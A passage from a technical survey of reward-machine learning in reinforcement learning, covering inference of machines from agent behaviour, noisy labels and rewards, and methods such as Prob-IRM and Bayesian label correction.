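| success | success before the B |
| failure | failure before the B |

If a program stores only the transitions that change the state, staying in "3 seen" needs no extra rule, so a search for the shortest description would return a machine that stays there. An agent trained with that machine would stop after three C's in every episode with four or more A's.

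With true rewards, the algorithm can keep adding states as longer sequences appear, but the remaining errors become harder to find. If A has a 1 in 2 chance of changing to B after each visit, one episode in eight has more than three A's, but only about one in 1,000 has more than ten. A 23-state machine that is correct for sequences of up to ten A's could pass a long series of tests.

A counting reward automaton with two working states and one counter fits the same data and is correct for every N. So whether the smallest machine is the right one depends on which kinds of machine the algorithm searches.

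### Inferring the machine from behaviour

Sometimes there are no recorded rewards, only the behaviour of an agent that already knows the task. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) work out how much of the machine an observer can learn from such behaviour. The observer knows the labels and the probability of each action in every environment state after every possible label sequence up to some length, but sees neither the rewards nor the machine state.

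They assume that the agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent takes better actions more often than worse ones, and it chooses uniformly at random when its choice makes no difference to the reward.

Let π_R(a | s, σ) be the probability that an agent with machine R takes action a in state s after the label sequence σ. Two machines R and R′ are policy-equivalent in an environment if

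π_R(a | s, σ) = π_R′(a | s, σ)

for every action a, every sequence σ that the environment can produce, and every state s in which σ can end. Machines that always give the same rewards are policy-equivalent, but so are many others. For example, adding 1 to every reward in a task that never ends leaves all the action probabilities unchanged.

Behaviour can identify a machine only up to this equivalence. Shehab and colleagues prove that the observer can get that far by knowing the agent's behaviour after all label sequences of length up to

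|S| × u²,

where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper limit on the number of machine states. As in their 2026 method, a SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that separates every pair of sequences after which the agent acts differently in the same environment state. A further step finds rewards that make the observed behaviour optimal.

They tested the method on six tasks:

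| Task | Environment states | Length of behaviour used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms in order | 16 | 6 | true machine |
| The same, with a hallway between rooms | 9 | 9 | true machine |
| Stack blocks in three arrangements in turn | 60 | 9 | true machine |
| Stack blocks in two arrangements, avoiding a third | 60 | 8 | a smaller machine than the true one |
| Robot arm reaches three targets in order | continuous | 1 million demonstrations | two possible machines |
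| Mice in a maze | 127 | 200 recordings of 22 steps | one machine with two states |

In the first task, the formula gives 16 × 4² = 256 labels, but six were enough. The solver found six machines, which differed only in the names of their states. The hallway (H) required longer sequences, because the shortest way to reach the last machine state grew from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C.

In the fourth task, the agent earns 1 on every step after it completes the two arrangements. If it ever makes the forbidden arrangement, it gets a single reward of 0.2 and then nothing more. In both cases its later actions make no difference, so it moves at random, and an observer who sees only its behaviour can't tell whether it has completed the task or ruined it.

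The solver found a machine with three states, although the true one has four. A machine can merge the two final states without changing the agent's behaviour by giving the whole value of success as a single reward on the step that completes the task. When Shehab and colleagues allowed four states, the solver found more than 1,000 solutions.

For the robot arm and the mice, the action probabilities had to be estimated from recorded behaviour. For the robot arm, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs were wrong, and no machine could separate every pair. A version of the solver that separates as many pairs as possible found two machines, the same two that remained when Shehab and colleagues used the true machine to remove the wrong pairs. The remaining doubt between the two therefore came from the limited data.

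The machine for the mice fits the behaviour of thirsty animals that first look for water and then explore or go home. Nobody knows the true machine, if there is one. Shehab and colleagues also limited the machine to two states, so the algorithm could not have found a third stage in the animals' behaviour.

### Recovering the labels as well

The 2026 method of Shehab and colleagues recovers the labelling function together with the machine. The same length, |S| × u², is sufficient for this method, but is now counted in environment states. Any machine and labelling function that fit the agent's behaviour up to that length also fit it after every longer history, so together they are policy-equivalent to the true pair in that environment.

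The recovered labels have no names. The solver may group four cells under "label 3", and a person has to recognise those cells as the danger zone. In a patrol of four rooms, 36 solutions remained, and they differed only in the names of the machine states or labels.

The difficulty is the amount of data. For the patrol, behaviour up to length 9 gave 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to separate, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Shehab and colleagues therefore developed an active method that queries selected histories. It starts with short histories and collects the candidate machines that fit them. It then finds pairs of longer histories that about half the candidates separate, and queries how the agent would act after each history.

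If the agent acts differently after the two histories, about half the candidates can be ruled out. In the patrol, histories of length 6 left 1,152 candidates, so five perfect halvings would have left the 36 correct ones. If the agent acts the same way after both, no candidates can be ruled out, because the agent can take the same actions in two different machine states.

When the questions were chosen using 200 sampled candidates, 29 of 30 trials reached the correct set by length 13. Random questions left an average of 378 candidates. The active method stored 292,000 pairs instead of 414 million and took 59 minutes instead of two hours.

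In a second task, a warehouse robot had to shuttle between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With 100 sampled candidates, all 15 trials succeeded by length 12, while random questions had made no progress by length 20.

Both tasks used grids of 16 cells, and the algorithm had access to the agent's exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues call the work a foundational step and leave richer robotic environments and estimation from limited data for later. The questions also require an agent that can show how it would act after a chosen history, which is easy with a program but harder with a mouse.

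### The same behaviour in one building, different behaviour in another

Policy equivalence compares machines only on sequences that one environment can produce. In the original coffee-room building, the correct machine and the one without the coffee condition can be policy-equivalent, because no agent can reach the office without passing the coffee. The new door makes that sequence possible, and the two machines reward that sequence differently. A proof of equivalence in the original building doesn't cover this case, no matter how long the histories it used.

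A learned machine can also have an error that an agent has no reason to trigger. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) infers a machine for an office with two coffee machines, where delivering strong coffee earns a reward of 2 and delivering weak coffee earns 1. The inferred machine has one wrong transition. If the agent steps on a decoration while carrying strong coffee, the machine moves to the state for carrying weak coffee.

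The error doesn't change the best behaviour in that office, which is to fetch the strong coffee and avoid the decorations. But suppose another office has a shortcut across a single decoration, and breaking it should forfeit the reward. Under the inferred machine, the agent still earns 1 for taking the shortcut. With γ = 0.9 and no slips, it would break the decoration whenever the shortcut saves at least seven moves, because 2 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.96 is less than 1.

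Observing the agent's behaviour after every possible history could reveal this error. An agent that had broken a decoration and had nothing left to gain would move at random, while the inferred machine implies that it should continue to the office. But a competent agent avoids decorations, so recordings of its behaviour contain few such histories.

### Can a person find the mistake?

Supporters of learned machines can reply that people can read and correct them, which is much harder with a neural network. The one-state machine from the coffee room has a single arrow, marked "office". A designer who wanted coffee would probably notice that coffee is missing from the diagram, and could fix this by adding one state.

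Researchers noticed the wrong transition for strong coffee when they inspected a diagram of the inferred machine. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Hasanbeig and colleagues saw from the learned automaton that the agent had found a shortcut to the key that skipped a ladder. They consider such automata easy for people to interpret, but their experiments measured how well agents learned and did not test how well people read the automata.

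This is weak evidence that readers would find errors in practice, because the researchers who found the wrong transition already knew the correct machine. A designer who needs an algorithm to infer the machine may not have a correct version to compare it with.

A learned machine may differ from the one that generated the rewards without being wrong. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020), a robot delivers mail or doughnuts on request, and the learned machine is smaller than the original because two pairs of states are merged. The reader has to work out whether the extra states were redundant or the data never showed the difference between them.

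Few people could check a machine with 218 states, like the largest one that Wu and colleagues reported, or choose between 1,000 machines with four states each. If the algorithm also invented the labels, the reader has to first work out what the labels mean.

People may find examples easier to judge than diagrams. A program can compare two candidate machines and find the shortest label sequence on which they disagree. For the coffee room, that sequence is {office}, and the program could prompt the designer to say whether an agent that reaches the office without coffee should earn the reward. No agent in that building could produce the sequence, but the designer can answer the question without changing the building.

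## What does label noise do to a system that learns its machine?

Most algorithms that infer a reward machine treat every recorded label as correct. They reject any machine that disagrees with even one trace, so a single sensor error can rule out the correct machine.

Suppose an agent fetches coffee by the four-move route (left, right, down, down), but the sensor misses the coffee. The episode is a success with the trace { }, { }, { }, { }, {office}. The correct machine is still in u₀ at the end of this trace, so the algorithm stores the trace as a counterexample and looks for another machine. The result depends on what else the agent has done:

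- Suppose it has also gone straight into the office (down, down), with the trace { }, { }, {office} and no reward. Any machine that fits both traces needs at least three working states, one more than the correct machine. One such machine counts empty labels in a cycle of three, so it rewards an agent that enters the office without coffee after one, four or seven empty labels.
- Suppose it has also taken the route down, up, down, down, which skips the coffee and earns nothing. This trace is identical to the successful one, so no machine of any size fits both. An exact search keeps adding states until it reaches a limit or runs out of time.

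ISA and similar algorithms delete empty labels, so they meet the second problem sooner. All three of these traces shrink to {office}.

Errors that never change can do the same damage. Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics*. Their office environment is a grid with two rows of five cells. The coffee is in the second cell of the top row, the office is in the fourth cell of the bottom row, and there are obstacles in the second and third cells of the bottom row. The sensor also reports an obstacle in the fourth cell of the top row, where there is none.

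From the coffee, the agent can go right, right and down, which is safe and earns the reward. It can also go right, down and right, which hits a real obstacle and earns nothing. Both routes produce the labels { }, {obstacle}, {office}, so no machine can reward only the first.

Some wrong labels are harmless. If the task is to bring either coffee or water, and the sensor labels the water as coffee, a suitable machine still exists because either drink completes the task.

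### Noisy rewards are a different problem

Rewards can be noisy even when the labels are perfect. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) use a grid world where an agent must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum, and take it to market without falling into a trap. Prices and ore purity vary, so two episodes with the same sequence of labels can end in rewards of 0.95 and 1. An ordinary reward machine always gives the same rewards for the same sequence of labels, so it can't fit both episodes.

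A stochastic reward machine has a probability distribution over rewards on each transition instead of a fixed reward. The learner only has to get each transition's expected reward right, because machines with the same expected rewards have the same optimal policies.

The agent can find the averages by repeated sampling. Whenever a trace contradicts the current machine, the agent repeats the route many times, and an ordinary algorithm then fits a machine to the average rewards. This is slow, and in an unpredictable environment the agent may rarely see the same trace twice.

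Corazza and colleagues' own method needs no repeats, but the user must know a bound ε on how far a reward can be from its average. A machine fits if every observed reward r is close enough to the expected output o of its transition:

|o − r| ≤ ε.

With ε = 0.1, rewards of 0.95 and 1 on the same transition allow any o from 0.9 to 1.05. A later reward of 1.3 would need an o of at least 1.2, so it can't belong to that transition. The algorithm first tries to fix a contradiction by adjusting the outputs of the current machine, and searches for a new structure only if that fails. It then sets each output to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards seen on that transition. (A variant for lopsided noise uses the average.)

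The method can fail if the noise in one reward hides the difference between it and another. If one transition gives a reward between 0.1 and 0.2 and another gives a reward between 0 and 1, then ε is 0.5. An output of 0.5 then fits both transitions, although their true average rewards are 0.15 and 0.5.

In the mining task, agents using this method reached the best policy sooner than agents that repeated each contradictory route 20 times. JIRP, Xu and colleagues' exact-fit method, timed out while building larger and larger machines. In a farming task where the state of the field changes at random, the agent with repeated sampling got stuck trying to collect just five samples of a trace. JIRP timed out again, while this method learned the best policy. Without noise, all three methods did equally well on both tasks.

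This approach doesn't solve noisy labels, because it relies on correct labels to show which rewards belong together. When the sensor misses the coffee, the algorithm records a correct reward of 1 under the wrong trace, alongside visits to the office that earned 0. Raising ε to 0.5 would allow one transition to fit both rewards, but the machine could then give 0.5 for any visit to the office, with or without coffee.

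### How Prob-IRM handles uncertain labels

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, a method that lets the learned machine leave some traces unexplained. Parać and colleagues extended it to continuous environments and neural-network policies in October 2026, and this description follows the later version.

The method starts with traces in which every proposition has a probability at each step. Suppose the agent delivers coffee, the coffee sensor's detection is right with probability 0.8, and the office sensor is perfect. The algorithm samples ten possible traces by drawing each proposition as true or false at each step according to its probability, then deletes empty labels and consecutive repeats. On average, eight of the ten samples are {coffee}, {office} and two are just {office}. All ten count as successes because the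 agent knows how the episode ended. The algorithm also adds the opening parts of successful and failed traces as unfinished examples.

The algorithm merges identical samples into a single example with a larger weight. It then rescales the weights to balance successes, failures and unfinished episodes, so that rare successes still count. In the main experiments, the weights add up to 3,200.

ILASP, which ISA also uses, then looks for the machine with the lowest total cost, counting the length of its rules and the weight of the examples it gets wrong. Here is an illustration with no failures, where successes and unfinished episodes have a weight of 1,600 each:

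| Example | Outcome | Weight | Correct machine | Machine that ignores coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {coffee}, {office} | success | 1,280 | fits | fits |
| {office} | success | 320 | doesn't fit | fits |
| {office} | unfinished | 800 | fits | doesn't fit |
| {coffee} | unfinished | 800 | fits | fits |

If an arrow with one condition carries a penalty of 3, as in one of Parac and colleagues' experiments, the correct machine has a total penalty of 6 + 320 = 326 and the other has 3 + 800 = 803. The learner therefore picks the correct machine, even though it leaves a tenth of the total weight unexplained. An exact search would reject every machine because {office} appears with two different outcomes.

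ISA adds states one at a time until a machine fits the examples. Prob-IRM can't do this, because a small machine that ignores many examples is always an acceptable answer and the search would stop too early. Prob-IRM therefore allows up to ten states from the start.

As the agent improves, it repeats the same few successful routes, and other informative traces become so rare that the algorithm could mistake them for noise. To prevent this, the algorithm generates extra examples from the current machine by listing its paths to success and failure and partial versions of those paths. These examples get a quarter of the usual weight. They made learning much faster in a task with four coloured balls and 80% sensors. However, a wrong machine will also generate some wrong examples.

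### When to learn a new machine

ISA learns a new machine whenever an episode contradicts its current one. With noisy labels, the contradiction might be a sensor error, so Prob-IRM uses the average over many episodes.

At the end of each episode, the algorithm takes the belief b that the machine assigned to the actual outcome and records an error of −ln b. If the agent succeeds, a belief in success of 0.8 gives an error of 0.22, while a belief of 0.05 gives an error of 3.00. ILASP searches again when the average error since the last search exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical belief of about 0.55.

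The agent has to start learning its policy again whenever the machine changes, so the algorithm has two safeguards against needless changes. It waits for a minimum number of episodes between searches, and it accepts a new machine only if that machine has a lower total cost than the current one. With these safeguards, the exact threshold made little difference in tests of values from 0 to 2.

### What Prob-IRM assumes

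The most important assumption is that the agent observes success and failure without error, for instance through a human supervisor, even when the agent is unsure whether it has coffee.

The evidence that {office} alone isn't enough comes from the outcomes in the table above. If the supervisor also approved some deliveries without coffee, those approvals would add weight to the example where {office} leads to success. With enough of these mistakes, the algorithm would select the machine that ignores coffee. The algorithm can't distinguish undetected coffee from a mistaken approval, because both produce the same example.

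The method also assumes that the probability of each proposition depends only on its own sensor. In the simulated tests, the agent knows how accurate each sensor is and how common each event is. The belief update treats errors on different steps as independent, so it has the weakness described earlier when a sensor repeats the same error in the same place.

### Results with noisy sensors

Parac and colleagues tested the method on office grids with random layouts and in WaterWorld, where the agent moves among twelve coloured balls and has to touch certain colours. They set the sensor confidence, which is the probability that an alarm is right, to 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8. In the main tests, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy. (In the task with coffee and mail, which the agent can collect in either order, both of those sensors were noisy.)

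The experiments compared Prob-IRM with ISA, with a recurrent network trained by PPO, and with agents that had a correct handcrafted machine and the same noisy sensors.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee to the office | solved at every noise level | did well only without noise | never succeeded consistently |
| Coffee and mail to the office | solved at every noise level | did well only without noise | failed |
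| Visit A, B, C and D in order | solved at 1.0 and 0.9, less reliable at 0.8 | did well only without noise | failed |
| Touch red, green and blue in order | solved at every noise level | did well only without noise | learned much more slowly |
| Touch red before green, and blue at any time | solved at every noise level | did well only without noise | solved, but more slowly |
| Touch red, green, blue and cyan in order | solved at every noise level | failed even without noise | made no progress |

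Agents given the handcrafted machine usually learned sooner than Prob-IRM agents, which had to find a machine first, but final performance was similar on most tasks. The exception was the four-place task at a confidence of 0.8, where Prob-IRM did worse because of one particularly difficult set of maps.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to ISA on the last task, which it had solved in earlier work. Parac and colleagues blame their parallel training setup, which gave ISA many contradictory traces at once and made ILASP time out. The recurrent network also had a memory layer of only 32 units, so a larger one might have done better.

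Parac and colleagues trained agents on increasingly long sequences of places at 80% confidence. Performance was high for up to three places, slipped at four and collapsed at five. They explain that the chance of a successful trace without errors falls exponentially with the length of the task. If each required label has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 51% for three places, 41% for four and 33% for five. This decline is gradual, so it may not be the only cause of the collapse. The number of ways to get a trace wrong also grows with its length.

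Finding the machine also takes more computation as tasks get longer and sensors get worse. ILASP took less than 0.01% of the running time for the coffee task at every noise level. For the four-place task, its share was:

| Sensor confidence | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.8% | 8.5% |
| 0.8 | 27% | 75% |

Noise in more sensors makes the search harder still. In the 2024 version, Parać and colleagues used noisy sensors for coffee, the office and decorations, and found the method reliably practical only at about 75% confidence or higher. At 50%, the experiments didn't finish within 24 hours.

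The threshold test described earlier used the same three noisy sensors, at 80% confidence. Learning worked at a threshold of 0.7, but a threshold of 0.9 left every trace empty, so no machine could separate successes from failures.

### When the learned machine did better than the correct one

With all three sensors noisy, agents that learned a machine for the coffee task did better than agents with the correct handcrafted one. False alarms can end an episode before the agent has delivered anything, and the handcrafted machine adds to this problem because it has an arrow straight from u₀ to success for labels that contain both coffee and office. Coffee and office are never true together in the grid, but when both sensors are uncertain, some belief can move along this arrow at every step.

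In the learned machine, belief in success builds more slowly, so fewer episodes end early. This makes it better for training agents with these sensors, but it doesn't describe the task more accurately. The correct machine led to the lower score here, so a learned machine's correctness can't be judged by an agent's score.

When simple trained classifiers replaced the simulated sensors, the order was reversed, and agents with the learned machine did slightly worse.

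### Switching between two wrong machines

ISA's guarantee that learning eventually stops doesn't hold for Prob-IRM, because a new machine can get examples wrong that the previous one got right. Parac and colleagues show that Prob-IRM could in principle switch between two wrong machines forever, even with perfect labels.

In their example, the agent succeeds if it visits either A or B. The examples have a total weight of 10, divided in proportion to how often each has occurred, and each arrow adds a penalty of 6. The correct machine has two arrows and gets every example right, so its total penalty is always 12.

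| Successful traces so far | Cost, A only | Cost, B only | Cost, both | Machine in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A | 6 | 16 | 12 | A only |
| 1 A, 1 B | 11 | 11 | 12 | A only |
| 1 A, 2 B | 12.7 | 9.3 | 12 | B only |
| 3 A, 2 B | 10 | 12 | 12 | A only |
| 3 A, 4 B | 11.7 | 10.3 | 12 | B only |

The less common example has a weight of at most 5, so ignoring it always incurs a smaller penalty than adding a second arrow. Infinite weights would prevent this and restore ISA's guarantee, but the machine would again have to account for every sensor error.

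Parac and colleagues think endless switching is unlikely in practice. The first few switches take only two new traces each, but the number then grows exponentially, and reaching the hundredth machine would take about 500 million traces. Trained agents also tend to repeat the same routes, which keeps the proportions stable. But these effects only slow the switching. In the example, the machine in use is wrong at every stage, and an agent trained with it would get no reward from it for half of the acceptable behaviour.

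The main experiments use much larger weights, so only very rare examples, which could include rare accidents, incur a smaller penalty when ignored than when explained. If successes, failures and unfinished episodes share the total weight of 3,200 equally, failures get about 1,067. An accident that accounts for 1 in 1,000 failure examples has a weight of about 1. The algorithm discards examples with a weight below 2 before the search begins, so the learned machine might have no rule against that accident.

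### Correcting the labels first

Verginis and colleagues instead improve the labels until an exact search can work. Their algorithm keeps a probability for each proposition in each cell and updates it by Bayes' rule after every sensor reading. Suppose a sensor fires on 80% of readings when coffee is present and 20% when it is absent. If the probability of coffee in a cell starts at 0.5, three readings in which the sensor fires raise it to 0.985, and one in which it doesn't fire then lowers it to 0.94. The algorithm treats a proposition as true in a cell if its probability there is at least 0.5.

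If the labels changed after every reading, earlier traces would no longer match later ones, so the algorithm keeps two sets of probabilities. It updates one after each reading and holds the other fixed while the agent learns a policy and uses JIRP's search to find the smallest machine that fits the traces. When the two sets differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm adopts the updated set, discards the machine, the stored traces and the action values, and starts learning again.

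Verginis and colleagues tested this on 75 floor plans of real houses, where the agent had to go to a bedroom or an office and then to the kitchen. With label updates, the algorithm found a machine for every floor plan, and the median training time was between 40,000 and 49,000 steps, depending on the sensor model. Without updates, the search took so long on 12 floor plans that the researchers left them out, and the median for the other 63 was about 190,000 steps. On a harder task with rooms to avoid, the algorithm without updates never found a machine.

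The restarts did little to slow learning in these experiments. The algorithm adopted new labels between two and seven times on average, mostly early on, and the labels stopped changing long before the agent had learned a good policy. In a separate test on an office grid, a sensor that was always wrong worked as well as a perfect one, because the algorithm knew the sensor's error rates and could reverse its readings. A sensor provides no information only if it fires equally often whether or not the event is present.

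The method provably converges to an optimal policy if the estimated labels eventually become correct and episodes are as long as Xu and colleagues' theorem requires. Machines with more than seven states took too long to infer.

This approach needs a more stable environment than Prob-IRM does. The 2024 Prob-IRM paper points out that this approach can't be used if the layout changes between episodes, because readings from one episode would no longer apply to the next. It also relies on repeated visits to the same place, which are hard to define in a continuous environment like WaterWorld. Parac and colleagues suggest that the two methods could be combined, with this approach improving the labels and Prob-IRM tolerating the remaining errors.

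Repeated readings correct random errors but not consistent ones. If a poster of a coffee cup in the office doorway sets off the sensor every time, each visit raises the probability the algorithm assigns to coffee being there. The true rewards contradict this, but the label update uses only sensor readings. Fetching the coffee (left, right, down, down) then produces the trace { }, {coffee}, { }, {coffee}, {office} and earns 1. Stepping in and out of the doorway (down, up, down, down) produces the same trace but earns 0, so the exact search again fails because no machine fits both results.
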